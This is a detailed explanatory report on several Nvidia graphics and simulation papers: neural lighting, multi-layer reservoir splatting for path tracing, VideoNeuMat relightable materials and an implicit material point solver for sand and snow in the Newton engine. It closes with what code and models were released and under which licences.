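On an RTX 5880 Ada, a workstation graphics card, the transformer takes 208 milliseconds and the second stage takes 368 milliseconds for a 512-by-512-pixel picture. If nothing in the scene moves, the program can reuse the codes and repeat only the second stage, but that still takes 22 times the 16.7 milliseconds available per frame in a game. A full HD picture has about eight times as many pixels, so the second stage could take nearly three seconds. The researchers say the method isn't yet fast enough for real-time use, and suggest writing more efficient code and training a smaller network.

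The conference version emphasizes scene size more. RenderFormer, a transformer that works directly on a scene's triangles, compares every triangle with every other, which limits it to about 4,000. The new method can handle scenes with millions of triangles because it replaces them with a fixed number of points. But 20,000 points can't capture every detail of a million triangles, which may be one reason for the light leaks around small objects.

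Other researchers are working on the same limit. *RenderFormer++* (2026) groups triangles into objects so that it needs fewer comparisons, but its training data have no textures. *RADIANT* (2026) also works from points. *RenderFormer-V2* adds fog-like materials and light from distant surroundings such as the sky.

A program can also solve the lighting for one scene in advance. Attimont, Subr and Soler (2026), in *Gaussian Light Transport*, fitted a model to a living room in 11.5 minutes, then rendered it in full HD at 63 frames a second. This approach is much better for somebody who will spend hours in the same room, while Xu and colleagues' network makes more sense for rendering thousands of different rooms.

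The network could also help a path tracer instead of replacing it. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained it to predict how much light arrives at a point from each direction, and a path tracer sent more rays towards the bright directions. With two paths per pixel, the picture had much less noise than when the path tracer chose directions from the material alone. This may be the safer use of the method, because a wrong prediction adds noise but doesn't change the brightness the picture converges to.

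### Choosing one path out of many

According to TechSpot, *Black Myth: Wukong* and Nvidia's *Portal RTX* use ReSTIR, the path-sharing technique behind several of Nvidia's papers, for global illumination and shadows.

ReSTIR relies on reservoir sampling, which picks one item from a stream without storing the whole stream. Suppose a pixel has three candidate paths with weights of 1, 3 and 6, where a larger weight means that the path probably carries more light. The program looks at them one at a time:

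1. It keeps the path with weight 1, since there is nothing else yet.
2. The path with weight 3 arrives, making the total 4. It replaces the stored path with a probability of 3/4.
3. The path with weight 6 arrives, making the total 10. It replaces the stored path with a probability of 6/10.

The program ends up with the last path 60% of the time. It ends up with the middle path if it picks that path in the second draw and doesn't replace it in the last, which has a probability of 3/4 × 4/10, or 30%. The first path remains after both draws with a probability of 1/4 × 4/10, or 10%. These odds match the weights, and the program only has to store one path and the running total, which together are called the reservoir.

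The program picks bright paths more often, so it has to correct for that. It divides the chosen path's brightness by the number of paths times that path's chance of being picked. The correct average here is 10/3, or about 3.3. If the weights are the paths' actual brightnesses, picking the path with brightness 6 gives 6 / (3 × 0.6), or about 3.3, and picking the path with brightness 1 gives 1 / (3 × 0.1), which is also about 3.3. In practice the weights are only approximate, so the results vary, but they are still right on average.

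For a single pixel in a single frame, this is no better than averaging the three paths. The benefit comes from reusing the winner in later frames and neighbouring pixels. *Decorrelating ReSTIR Samplers via MCMC Mutations* (2022) describes four steps per frame. The program picks a winner from new candidates, combines it with the winner from the previous frame, combines that with winners from neighbouring pixels, and uses the result to colour the pixel. If the earlier winner has a total weight of 10 and a new path has a weight of 5, the new path replaces it with a probability of 5/15. The earlier winner's total weight includes all the candidates it was chosen from, so after a few frames each pixel benefits from many more paths than the program traced for it.

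### When a hidden wall comes back into view

Sharing paths between frames works only if the program can find the same surface again. *Reservoir Splatting for Temporal Path Resampling and Motion Blur*, a 2025 method, takes the point where each old path first hit a surface, works out where that point appears in the new frame, and moves the path to that pixel. If something now blocks the view of the point, the method discards the path.

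If a carousel horse passes in front of a wall, the program has to start again from a single new path per pixel wherever the horse uncovers the wall. This leaves a trail of noise behind the horse, which can look like a ghostly shadow after denoising.

*Multi-Layer Reservoir Splatting for Temporal Reuse under Disocclusion*, by Hong, Zhang and colleagues, stores light paths in layers. The first layer holds paths for the closest surface at each pixel, the second holds paths for the next surface behind it, and so on. When a horse passes in front of a wall, the wall's paths stay in the second layer until the horse has moved on.

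Storing several complete layers is slow. A frame of the carousel scene took 42.8 milliseconds with five layers everywhere, compared with 15.5 for the single-layer method. The researchers cut the five-layer time to 22.5 milliseconds in two ways.

The first reduction in rays comes from sorting paths by distance. Finding the right layer exactly would mean tracing a ray through every surface in front of the hidden point and counting them. Instead, each layer covers distances up to 1% either side of a reference point. If the wall is 5 metres from the camera, its layer covers 4.95 to 5.05 metres. The program then needs at most two checks, one for whether the camera can see the point and one for whether anything blocks it within that range. The paper's text reports that this reduces the number of rays by up to 59%, but its table shows reductions of 8% to 51%.

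The program also stores a hidden surface only if the camera has seen it recently, or if it is within three pixels of one that qualifies. For example, it doesn't store a room at the far end of a building, because the room is unlikely to come into view from behind a passing horse. In the four test scenes, this reduced the number of hidden entries by 74% to 87% compared with storing every layer in full. The remaining entries still covered 66% to 90% of the pixels that came back into view.

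### Is the extra cost small?

Hong and colleagues tested the method on an RTX 4090 at full HD resolution. They gave the older method extra paths or extra neighbours in the affected areas so that it took about as long as the new one. The table shows the better variant for each scene. The error, measured before denoising, is the average difference from the correct picture relative to that picture's brightness, so 1 means 100%.

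| Scene | Single layer: time (ms) | Error | Single layer with extra work: time (ms) | Error | Multiple layers: time (ms) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bistro | 10.0 | 1.016 | 10.9 | 1.007 | 10.9 | 0.942 |
| Subway | 6.5 | 1.483 | 9.8 | 1.391 | 9.6 | 1.186 |
| Emerald Square | 13.8 | 1.001 | 18.0 | 0.963 | 17.3 | 0.865 |
| Carousel | 15.5 | 1.863 | 22.8 | 1.733 | 22.5 | 1.631 |

The new method reduces the error by 7% to 20% compared with a single layer. In about the same computing time, its error is 6% to 15% lower than that of the best variant, so the layers are a better use of that time than tracing more paths. These figures are averages over the whole picture, but only 1% to 17% of the pixels had just come into view. The improvement in those areas must be much larger, and it is easy to see in the researchers' pictures.

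Rendering takes 9% longer in Bistro, 45% longer in Carousel and 48% longer in Subway. The abstract describes the overhead as small, which fits Bistro but not the other two. In Carousel and Emerald Square, the extra time pushes a frame past 16.7 milliseconds, the limit for 60 frames per second, on one of the fastest consumer graphics cards of its generation, and a game would still need time for everything else. Memory use rises from 380 MB to between 428 and 731 MB.

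The method can't help with surfaces that haven't been on screen before, including those that enter from the edge. It also doesn't support motion blur or a camera lens that blurs the background. It does improve the denoised picture. In a test with Nvidia's denoiser, the older method left blobs of colour in some foliage, while the new one kept more detail. The researchers show this in pictures but don't measure it.

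### A material from a video

A renderer also needs f, the part of the equation that describes the material. For a patterned surface, f depends on six numbers: two for the location on the surface, two for the direction of the light and two for the direction of the camera. A photograph shows the surface in only one kind of light, so if an artist wraps a photograph of brushed copper around a vase, the highlights stay where they were in the photograph even when the lamp moves.

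Laboratories can measure f with a gonioreflectometer, an instrument that moves a light and a camera around a sample. *VideoNeuMat* (Xue, Hadadan and colleagues, 2026) trains a video generator to imitate this measurement. Video generators are trained on huge numbers of real videos and can produce convincing rust, leather or moss, whereas collections of digital materials are small and the materials in them often look artificial.

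The researchers start with Wan 2.1, the video model that ArtiFixer also uses, and train it further on videos of more than 5,600 digital materials. Each video shows a flat, square sample with real bumps and dents. In the first half of its 81 frames, the camera looks straight down while a light circles the sample. In the second half, the light stays overhead while the camera circles. The trained model can then generate a video with the same camera and light movements from a typed description of a material or a photograph.

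The captions for the training videos don't mention lighting, so that the model connects words such as "rough" with the material and not with a particular lamp. The researchers also use an ordinary perspective view. Laboratories usually prefer flattened images, in which each pixel always shows the same spot, but these look very different from the videos Wan was trained on. When the researchers trained a version on flattened images, its materials scored slightly lower for realism.

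### Making it relightable

The second stage turns the video into a compact material. The obvious method, repeatedly rendering a guess, comparing it with the video and adjusting it, takes an hour and a half per material and often goes wrong. The generated frames aren't perfectly consistent, so no single material fits them all, and nothing in this method constrains how the material looks from angles the video doesn't show.

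Xue and colleagues instead adapt a smaller version of Wan to do the conversion in one pass, which takes about 4 seconds. It receives 17 of the 81 frames and outputs two grids of numbers, called feature textures. Two small networks, the same for every material, turn these into colours:

shift = N₁(T₁ at u, camera direction)

colour = N₂(T₂ at u + shift, light direction, camera direction)

Here u is a location on the surface, T₁ and T₂ are the textures, and N₁ and N₂ are the networks. The shift imitates depth on a surface that stays flat. Seen from the side, a raised brick hides some of the mortar behind it, so the program looks up the brick's colour at points where mortar would be visible from above.

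In every frame of the video, either the light or the camera is directly overhead, so the video never shows a material with both at an angle, such as evening sunlight on a floor seen by someone standing in the room. To cover such cases, the researchers trained the converter on digital materials whose appearance they could calculate from any angle. The converter received the usual frames, but training penalized its errors in other views, including 81 with different combinations of light and camera positions. Training took just over five and a half days on 64 Nvidia A100 processors.

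Part of the converter's accuracy comes from starting with the video model Wan. Its PSNR was 24.3 decibels when it started from Wan and 22.5 when it started from random weights, so starting from Wan reduced the squared error by about a third. Using 5 frames instead of 17 lowered the PSNR to 23.5, and using 41 didn't improve it.

### Does it look real, and is it right?

To measure realism, Xue and colleagues compared 783 generated clips as a group with real videos, using a measure called FVD, for which lower is better. The generated clips scored 118, and videos of the digital training materials scored 139. The generated clips also did better on a second measure, designed for judging materials, scoring 0.63 against 0.55 for the training materials. The generator therefore seems to have kept what it learned about real surfaces instead of just copying its training examples.

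But both scores measure the videos from the first stage, and the converter can lose detail afterwards. At 24.3 decibels, a typical pixel is off by about 6% of the full brightness range, and that test used clean digital materials. The researchers describe FVD as a check on whether the model's output still resembles real video, not as a measure of whether a material is correct.

The best test of the whole process used seven materials from a commercial library that was not used in training. From one picture of each material, VideoNeuMat and two earlier methods predicted how it would look from other angles. VideoNeuMat had the lowest error on every measure and did particularly well on surfaces with deep relief. The sample was small, though, and these materials were digital too. For materials generated from text, the researchers compared their results with published pictures from three other methods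 and judged their own the most realistic, but they did not ask independent viewers.

None of these tests compares a generated material with measurements of a real one. That hardly matters for a film, where weathered copper only has to look convincing, but a car company that wants to know how a particular paint will reflect the sun would still have to measure the paint. The converter's training data also included no translucent, layered or fibrous materials, although the generator can make videos of fur and fabric.

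### Which of them could help train robots?

The lighting network has the clearest potential use in robot training, although Xu and colleagues didn't test it on a robot. A controller that relies on camera images should practise in many rooms with different lamps and furniture, and the network can handle a new room without being fitted to it. Slight errors in colour may not matter much if engineers vary the colours anyway. At 0.58 seconds per picture, a graphics card would need just under a week to produce a million small pictures of changing scenes. That is acceptable for preparing training data in advance, but too slow for a robot that practises in a simulator and needs a new image after every movement.

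Multi-layer reservoir splatting is mainly for games, where a computer has only a few milliseconds to render each frame. A developer who renders robot training images overnight can trace more paths instead. NVIDIA's graphics group lists RTX Path Tracing among the products based on its research, which also suggests that the method will most likely be used in games. Related techniques could still help simulate a robot's sensors. For example, *ToF ReSTIR* (2026) adapts reservoir sampling to time-of-flight cameras, which measure distance by timing how long light takes to return.

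VideoNeuMat mainly serves artists in games and film, and NVIDIA presents it as a tool for creators. Its materials could make simulated rooms look more varied, but they describe only how a surface reflects light. Somebody would still have to set the friction of a generated ice surface by hand to make it slippery. None of the three methods would make a difference to controllers such as SONIC, which don't use camera images.

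## How does the new solver simulate snow, sand and stiff solids?

The solver represents a material as particles, computes the forces on a grid, and solves together for the velocities and stresses at the end of each time step. This lets it take much longer steps than simpler methods when a material is stiff. Daviet (2026), in *Mixed Material Point Methods for Stiff Elastoplasticity*, used it to pour 49 million particles of sand over a model city, which took 4 seconds of computing per frame on a single graphics processor. "Mixed" refers to the main idea, solving for velocities and stresses together, but Nvidia's briefing slide left the word out of the title. The solver is part of Newton, an open-source physics engine, and contains no neural network.

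Gilles Daviet, the paper's only author, developed physics tools for visual effects at Weta Digital for five years before joining Nvidia in 2021, according to NVIDIA's *Gilles Daviet*. His new method extends a method for granular materials that he and Bertails-Descoubes published in 2016.

### Elastic and plastic deformation

Elastic deformation disappears when the load is removed, as when a squeezed rubber ball regains its shape, while plastic deformation remains. Snow deforms in both ways. A boot leaves a print, but the snow under it rises very slightly when the boot lifts.

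IIT Delhi's *Plasticity and the material point method*, a set of course slides, defines plastic deformation as a change in the material's rest shape, the shape it would take with no load on it. A simulation can therefore split the total deformation F into an elastic part and a plastic part:

F = F_E · F_P

Suppose a boot squeezes a block of snow from 10 centimetres tall to 9, and the block recovers to 9.1 when the boot lifts. In the vertical direction, F under the boot is 0.90, F_P is 0.91 and F_E is about 0.989. Only F_E produces a force, so the snow pushes back as if squeezed by about 1%, not 10%.

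A yield criterion sets the limit of elastic behaviour. For sand, a common choice is the Drucker–Prager criterion, which in its simplest form is

shear stress ≤ μ · pressure

where shear stress is the force per area that makes layers slide past each other, and μ is the friction coefficient. Below the limit, a heap of sand behaves like a solid. At the limit, it flows. With μ = 0.6, a slope can stand at up to about 31 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.6. Sand thrown into the air is under no pressure, so it has no resistance to shear and scatters.

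Snow sticks together, so it can also withstand some pulling, and it hardens as it packs down. One set of equations can cover both materials if the user can change these limits.

### One step of the material point method

Engineers often simulate solids on a mesh of connected cells that deforms with the object. This works well for a beam, but when sand pours through a street, grains that started as neighbours end up far apart and the mesh tangles. The material point method (MPM) stores the material on particles with no fixed neighbours, and calculates how they affect one another on a new grid at each time step. Each particle represents a small lump of material, usually containing many grains.

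A basic step works like this:

1. Each particle passes its mass and momentum to the nearby grid nodes, giving more to the closer ones. The program divides momentum by mass to get each node's velocity.
2. The program calculates the stress from each particle's elastic deformation and converts it into forces on the nodes. It adds gravity and contact with obstacles, then updates the velocities.
3. Each particle takes a weighted average of the new velocities around it and moves.
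4. The program updates each particle's deformation. If the stress now exceeds the yield limit, the program brings it back to the limit and records the excess deformation as permanent.

For example, suppose two one-gram particles lie between two nodes. One is a quarter of the way from the left node to the right and moves right at 4 centimetres a second. The other is three quarters of the way along and is still. With linear weights, the left node receives 0.75 grams from the moving particle and 0.25 from the still one, and the right node receives the rest. Each node then has a mass of 1 gram. The left node moves at 3 centimetres a second and the right one at 1.

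If no forces act, the particles get back velocities of 2.5 and 1.5. Total momentum is still correct, but the difference between them has shrunk from 4 to 1, as if the material were thick syrup. Newton's default transfer scheme, APIC, reduces this loss by also storing on each particle how the velocity changes around it.

The grid makes collisions between lumps of sand easy to handle, because the lumps affect the same nodes. It also limits detail, so two objects within about a cell of each other may behave as if they were touching.

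### Why stiffness is costly

In the steps above, the forces depend on where the material is at the start, which makes the method explicit. An explicit step has to be short enough that sound, the wave that carries a push through the material, can't cross more than about one grid cell. The speed of sound is roughly

c = √(E / ρ)

where E is the stiffness and ρ the density. A solid with a stiffness of 1 gigapascal and a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre has a sound speed of √(10⁹ / 1,000), or 1,000 metres a second. Sound crosses a 1-centimetre cell in 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.00001 seconds, so the program needs about 100,000 steps for each second of simulated time.

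Round figures for other materials show how much the number of steps varies:

| Material | Stiffness | Density (kg/m³) | Speed of sound (m/s) | Steps per second with 1 cm cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rubber | 1 MPa | 1,000 | 32 | 3,200 |
| Solid in the example | 1 GPa | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Concrete | 30 GPa | 2,400 | 3,500 | 350,000 |

Halving the width of the cells puts eight times as many in the same volume and doubles the number of steps, so the work grows about sixteenfold.

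Materials that barely change volume are also difficult to simulate. Rubber, for example, bends easily but is very hard to compress, and pressure waves travel faster through materials that resist compression more. Poisson's ratio describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed, and is 0.5 for a perfectly incompressible material. At a ratio of 0.49, the wave speed is about four times √(E / ρ). At exactly 0.5, it is infinite, so no explicit time step is short enough.

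### Using the forces at the end of the step

An implicit method uses the forces that will act at the end of the step. A weight on a spring shows why this helps. If the spring has stiffness k, the weight has mass m, and somebody releases the weight at a distance x from rest, its position after one step of length Δt is:

explicit: (1 − a) · x

implicit: x / (1 + a)

where a = Δt² · k / m. Suppose x is 1 millimetre and the step is long enough that a = 100. The explicit method overshoots to 99 millimetres on the other side, and by the next step it has put the weight 9.7 metres away. The implicit method moves it to 0.01 millimetres from rest, and the weight stays there instead of flying off.

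This is stable but not very accurate, because a real spring would keep vibrating. The lost vibrations hardly matter when simulating a sandpit, but they would matter to an engineer studying how an impact travels through concrete.

Daviet aims for time steps at the "CFL rate" (short for Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy), where the limit on step length depends on how fast the material moves, not on its speed of sound. If sand falls at 5 metres a second through 1-centimetre cells, it crosses one cell in 2 milliseconds. With steps of that length, the solver needs 500 steps per simulated second instead of 100,000.

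The implicit method is faster in this example only if each of its steps takes less computing time than 200 explicit ones. The end-of-step forces depend on velocities that the program hasn't calculated yet, so it has to solve equations for all the nodes together. The particles also move from cell to cell, so which nodes affect each other changes at every step. Jiang (2025), in *Substepping the Material Point Method*, warns that without advanced techniques and heavily optimized code, solving the equations often takes more time than the larger steps save. Jiang's alternative runs many small explicit steps inside a large one, so that other software can treat the result as a single implicit step.

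### What changes when the material yields

Yielding makes the equations harder to solve because the material then follows different rules. In an elastic solid, doubling the deformation roughly doubles the stress. Once a patch of sand reaches its yield limit, shearing it further doesn't increase the stress unless the pressure changes.

Suppose one patch is under a pressure of 1,000 pascals and the friction coefficient μ is 0.6, so the patch can withstand 600 pascals of shear. If stopping its movement would take 900 pascals, the patch slides, and some of the load shifts to the patch beside it. The neighbour's pressure may then rise from 1,000 to 1,200 pascals, which raises its shear limit to 720 pascals and may stop it from sliding. Because the pressures and the sliding depend on each other, the program can't work out one before the other.

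Dense sand expands a little when sheared because the grains have to climb over one another, an effect called dilatancy. The simplest mathematical rule derives the direction of flow from the yield criterion, but for sand it predicts far too much expansion. Researchers therefore use a separate rule for the direction, which creates another difficulty because the equations no longer follow directly from minimizing the material's energy.

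That loss matters because minimization gives a program a reliable way to improve its answer. Xuan Li of the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues added terms to the elastic energy so that minimization also accounts for plastic flow. They used this approach for metal, sand, snow and foam.

### Why "mixed"?

A mixed method treats velocity and stress as separate unknowns and solves for both, whereas the standard method solves for velocity and calculates stress from it. The elastic part of the relationship can then take the form

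elastic deformation = stress / stiffness

The standard form multiplies deformation by stiffness, so in a very stiff material, a tiny error in deformation causes a large error in stress. In the mixed form, the right-hand side approaches zero as stiffness increases. In the limit, the equation requires that the material doesn't deform elastically. This is why mixed methods suit materials that are nearly rigid or incompressible.

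They also help avoid "locking", in which a simulated material becomes far stiffer than it should be because the grid has too little freedom to move. In three dimensions, a large grid has about one node per cell, and each node has three velocity components. If a cell contains eight particles and each must keep its volume, the program must satisfy eight conditions with about three adjustable numbers, so the material may hardly move.

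Using fewer particles would reduce the number of conditions but make the calculated forces less accurate, according to *Treatment of near-incompressibility and volumetric locking in higher order material point methods* (2024). A mixed method can instead use one pressure per cell, which imposes one volume condition for every three velocity components. The solver uses a similar arrangement by default, according to Newton's documentation, with constant strain in each cell and velocities that vary smoothly between the nodes.

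Daviet tested several combinations of velocity and stress grids, including on a twisting elastic beam. He found that trilinear velocities, the simplest smooth option, were often competitive with more elaborate ones. A trilinear scheme connects each particle to the 8 corners of its cell, while quadratic splines, a common choice in MPM, connect it to 27 nodes. With the trilinear scheme, each node shares particles with at most 27 nodes, counting itself, instead of 125, so the program has much less data to read and fewer connections to process.

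Other researchers have found that simpler connections help. *MPM Lite* (2026) uses linear weights, calculates forces without summing over particles, and reports large speedups for implicit simulation.

Daviet's equations form a symmetric optimization problem, which means the program can solve them by minimizing a function, and any two unknowns affect each other equally. This rules out some of the cases that make plastic materials slow or unreliable to solve.

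### Solving it on a graphics processor

Textbook methods can solve such equations exactly, but they need far more computation as the number of unknowns grows. *A Convex Formulation of Material Points and Rigid Bodies with GPU-Accelerated Async-Coupling* (2025) explains that existing robot simulators often rely on direct solvers whose work grows with the cube of that number. Ten times as many unknowns take a thousand times the work. These solvers also run largely in sequence, so they make poor use of a graphics processor's thousands of parallel units.

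Newton's solver approaches the answer gradually. Its default method, Gauss–Seidel, goes through the grid place by place:

1. It calculates the stress that would satisfy the equations at one place if everything else stayed the same.
2. If that stress breaks the yield limit, it replaces it with an allowed one and lets the material flow.
3. It updates the velocities of the surrounding nodes.
4. It moves on, using the new velocities, and starts another pass when it has covered the grid.

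Processing the cells one at a time would be no better for a graphics processor. The usual solution is to sort them into groups in which no two cells share a node, then process the cells within each group in parallel. In a regular grid with trilinear velocities, eight groups are enough.

By default, the solver makes at most 250 passes per step and stops early if the error falls below 0.0001, a tolerance ten times as loose as in version 1.0.0. Users can also choose the Jacobi method, which updates every place at once. Jacobi is easier to run in parallel, but each pass carries the effect of a change only to neighbouring cells, so 250 passes can't carry a push from the top to the bottom of a column of sand 500 cells tall.

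The solver partly makes up for this with a warm start, using the stresses from the previous step as its first guess. In a heap of sand at rest, the stresses barely change between steps, so the solver has little left to compute. The guess is poor after a sudden impact.

The documentation describes the solver as having "unconditional stability with respect to the time step", meaning that a long step won't make errors grow out of control. The result can still be inaccurate, and if the solver reaches its limit on passes, it returns an answer that only roughly satisfies the equations. The documentation also describes the method as less versatile than traditional explicit MPM.

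### From a city of sand to a concrete armadillo

Daviet's largest demonstration drops a block of sand onto a model city, where it rushes through narrow streets and around tall buildings. The solver takes four seconds to simulate each frame of 49 million particles, or about 12 million particles a second. If the animation runs at 24 frames a second, a ten-second shot takes 16 minutes, which is practical for a film. A game at 60 frames a second would need to compute each frame 240 times as fast.

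The project page doesn't give another solver's time for the same scene, so this figure alone can't show how much faster the new method is. The number of particles is also a poor guide to accuracy, which depends on cell size and how closely the solver approached the answer in each step.

Newton has a function that makes sand look finer by scattering extra grains around each particle for rendering and moving them with the flow. The particles themselves aren't individual grains, and the extra grains aren't included in the force calculation, so a close-up can show more detail than the solver simulates.

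In other scenes, a crack spreads through a layer of snow and releases an avalanche, and an industrial press breaks a concrete armadillo. The method can also simulate incompressible fluids. This is an impressive range for one set of equations, and it supports Daviet's claim that the method covers much more than sand. But it would take a comparison with a real block in a press to show whether the simulated concrete cracks under the right load.

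The user also has to choose the material's properties. Newton has twelve settings for each particle, including stiffness, friction, viscosity, the pressure at which the material crushes and how fast it hardens. These allow fine control, but wet snow and fresh powder need different values, which somebody has to measure or guess.

### What Newton is and who maintains it

Newton is a physics engine for robotics that runs mainly on graphics processors. Disney Research, Google DeepMind and Nvidia started it, and the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, accepted it as a project on 29 September 2025. Newton's community builds and maintains the engine, according to its package page, but it still depends on Nvidia's Warp, a tool for writing graphics-processor programs in Python. Toyota Research Institute and the simulation company Lightwheel also work on Newton, according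 to NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*.

Different solvers handle different parts of a scene. In *Newton 1.0 GA Release Announcement & Roadmap*, momo-van lists MuJoCo Warp for robots with rigid parts, Disney's Kamino for complex mechanisms, and Vertex Block Descent for cables, cloth and rubber. The implicit MPM solver handles granular material. The cables and cloth in Docca's examples for Isaac Lab 3.0, Nvidia's robot-training software, therefore probably relied on Vertex Block Descent rather than Daviet's solver.

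Daviet describes his solver as a "first-party module" of Newton, so Nvidia's announcement refers to code that users already have. The documentation for Newton 1.0.0 describes an implicit MPM solver for granular materials, based roughly on the 2016 method. Version 1.1.0 expanded the solver, according to momo-van's *Release v1.1.0*, and later documentation adds elastoplastic materials, viscosity, dilatancy, hardening and softening. These additions closely match what the 2026 paper adds to the earlier method, but the documentation still cites only the 2016 paper, so the code may differ from the new paper in some details.

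### A robot on soft ground

The most obvious use in robotics is walking on ground that gives way. Momo-van suggests using it on rough terrain, and the Linux Foundation mentions walking on snow. Digging, scooping and pouring would also fit the method, because each uses a rigid tool to move loose material.

Such tasks require the robot and the ground to act on each other. Daviet shows a robot walking on sand with one-way and two-way coupling. With one-way coupling, the robot's feet push the sand aside, but it walks as if on a hard floor. With two-way coupling, the sand also pushes back, and the robot adjusts its stride.

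To set this up, a developer gives the MPM solver the shape, mass and movement of each part of the robot. The solver treats these parts as obstacles when it calculates the sand's flow. It outputs the impulses (force multiplied by time) between sand and robot and where they acted, and the program passes these to the rigid-body solver. If the developer enters a mass of zero for a part, the MPM solver treats that part's movement as fixed.

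Contact on a grid is approximate, so particles can gradually sink into a foot. Newton has an extra function that pushes them back out, and Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab_newton.physics.mpm_manager_cfg* includes a setting for it that is off by default. Accuracy also depends on cell size. Newton's default cells are 10 centimetres wide, so a 20-centimetre foot would cover only two of them. Cells 2 centimetres wide give a much better footprint, but the same volume of sand needs 125 times as many.

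Training a controller in simulation multiplies the computation, because thousands of copies of the robot practise at once. With 2-centimetre cells and eight particles in each, 10,000 particles fill a patch about 30 centimetres square and 10 centimetres deep, barely enough for the robot to take one step. Giving 4,096 robots a patch each would take 41 million particles, nearly as many as in the city scene. If each frame took about as long to compute as in that scene and covered 1/24 of a second, an hour of computing would give the robots less than two days of experience in total, compared with 170 days if the simulation ran in real time.

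This estimate is rough, and coarser cells would help a lot. But it suggests that developers may do better training a controller mostly on simple ground and using simulated sand for final training or testing. The project page shows a simulated robot adjusting to sand, but it doesn't show that training there helps a real robot.

### Is it AI?

The solver uses numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics concerned with calculating approximate answers to equations. It has no training data or learned weights. Its "optimization" means minimizing a function at each time step to find the stresses in the material. It carries only the material's state and a first guess at the stresses forward to the next step, so it doesn't improve with use.

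Digital Citizen's headline puts all 22 papers under "simulation and physical AI", which fits Daviet's solver because the label includes simulation. iXBT wrote in its headline that all 22 developments use AI to work with physics, but this solver doesn't. GamesBeat describes it better, as a new solver for materials that are hard to simulate.

Nvidia says the group Daviet belongs to works on machine learning as well as traditional solvers, and tends to prioritize accuracy over real-time speed. The solver could supply training data for a faster neural network, much as path tracing did for the lighting method.

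More computation can reduce errors in Daviet's solver, whereas it doesn't remove a light leak from the lighting network's output. A user can rerun the solver with smaller cells, shorter steps or more passes, and if the result changes, the earlier settings were too coarse. This test can't reveal a wrong friction coefficient, because finer settings only make the solver calculate more precisely how sand with that coefficient would behave.

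## What can other people download and run?

By December 2026, developers could download code and trained models for at least four of the five papers that Nvidia named in its July post: MotionBricks, ARDY, ArtiFixer and VideoNeuMat. For the fifth, GPC, Nvidia had published the training code and part of the trained system by July. Companies can use the MotionBricks and ARDY models in commercial products, but ArtiFixer is for research and development only. Nobody outside Nvidia can exactly reproduce the movement models, because Nvidia trained them on proprietary motion-capture data.

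### What Nvidia promised

In its July post, Nvidia described the papers it linked as "openly available, with the code and models free to download". But Mujtaba, reporting on the press briefing, wrote that Nvidia would put code, data and whatever else people needed to reproduce the work on GitHub and similar sites. Digital Citizen also described the release as a plan.

ArtiFixer's weights were posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on 4 June, and ARDY's on 10 July. But MotionBricks was available only as a preview for the G1 robot, and a central part of GPC was missing.

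| Paper | Code | Trained weights | Training data | Licence | Released in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionBricks, preview | Demo and training scripts | G1 robot | Proprietary, with an open subset | Code: Apache 2.0. Weights: NVIDIA Open Model License, commercial use allowed | 27 April |
| MotionBricks, standalone | Demos and editors, no training code | Human and G1 | Proprietary | Code: Apache 2.0. Weights: NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, commercial use allowed | By 20 November |
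| ARDY | Demo and tools for generating motion | Two human versions, two for the G1 | Proprietary | Code: Apache 2.0. Weights: NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, commercial use allowed | 10 July (weights) |
| GPC | Training workflow | Tracking controller only, as of July | Proprietary in the paper, open subset for the released controller | Code: Apache 2.0 | 1 July |
| ArtiFixer | Training, testing and use | Main version | DL3DV-10K, a separate release | Weights: NVIDIA License, research and development only | 4 June (weights) |
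| VideoNeuMat | Yes | Three video generators and the converter | More than 5,600 digital materials | Code: MIT. Base video model: Apache 2.0 | Date not given |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences that let companies use, change and sell the code. The NVIDIA Open Model License and Open Model Agreement are Nvidia's own terms for model weights. The License requires users to credit Nvidia and follow its rules on "trustworthy AI". The Agreement lets people redistribute modified models, subject to its terms.

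ArtiFixer has a stricter licence, the standard Nvidia one that also covered the earlier Difix3D+. Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Open Sources GEN3C and Difix3D+ at CVPR 2025* (2025) reported that companies had to contact Nvidia before using Difix3D+ commercially. An architecture firm should therefore ask Nvidia before using ArtiFixer for a paying client, whereas a studio can sell a game whose characters move with MotionBricks.

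The solver for snow and sand has no weights to release, and anyone can download it as part of Newton.

### MotionBricks as a preview

The MotionBricks preview came out on the same day as the preprint, as a folder in GR00T Whole-Body Control, Nvidia's software for controlling humanoid robots. In the demo, the user steers an on-screen G1 with the keyboard and can make it box, crawl on its elbows or walk like a zombie. The weights take up about 2.2 GB.

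Wang and colleagues also included training scripts, which run on synthetic data by default. That data is enough to check that the program works, but not to teach a model how people move. For that, users can download Bones-SEED, the open part of the motion collection. The preview's documentation lists Bones-SEED as having 350,000 clips, but that is the size of the full proprietary collection, and Bones-SEED has only 40% as many.

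The researchers said in April that the complete training pipeline was about a month away, and NVIDIA gave the same estimate on the project's web page. But the standalone release doesn't include one, according to Maier, who reviewed it in November.

### What the standalone release adds

The main addition for game developers is a model for a 30-joint human skeleton. The preview supported only the G1 robot, while the standalone release includes a model for each. Each model comes in a full-precision version and a faster, lower-precision one. The files use ONNX, a common format that lets developers run a network outside the software used to train it.

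Four small applications show how to use the models:

- The Inbetweener generates movement through poses that the user places.
- Scene Preview lets a character walk, run, crouch, vault, duck and sit in a test scene.
- Two editors let users create their own scenes and smart primitives, the rules that turn a command into target poses. To define a jump, for example, the user places a few poses around a box, and the model generates the movement between them.

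Nvidia doesn't accept outside contributions to the repository. It also licenses the sample motion clips for evaluation only, so a developer who builds a game with the released models has to find or make other target poses.

### How the released model differs from the paper

The released model is close to the one in the paper, but not identical:

| | Paper | Standalone release |
|---|---|---|
| Movement generated at a time | 0.4 to 2.1 seconds | About 0.6 to 1.9 seconds |
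| Parameters in the pose module | 150 million | 136 million |
| Training clips | 315,162 | 313,526 |
| Clips held back for testing | About 35,000 | 4,881 |
| Main demonstration | Unreal Engine 5 | Scene Preview, a simpler version |
| Physical G1 | Shown in pictures and video | Not evaluated |

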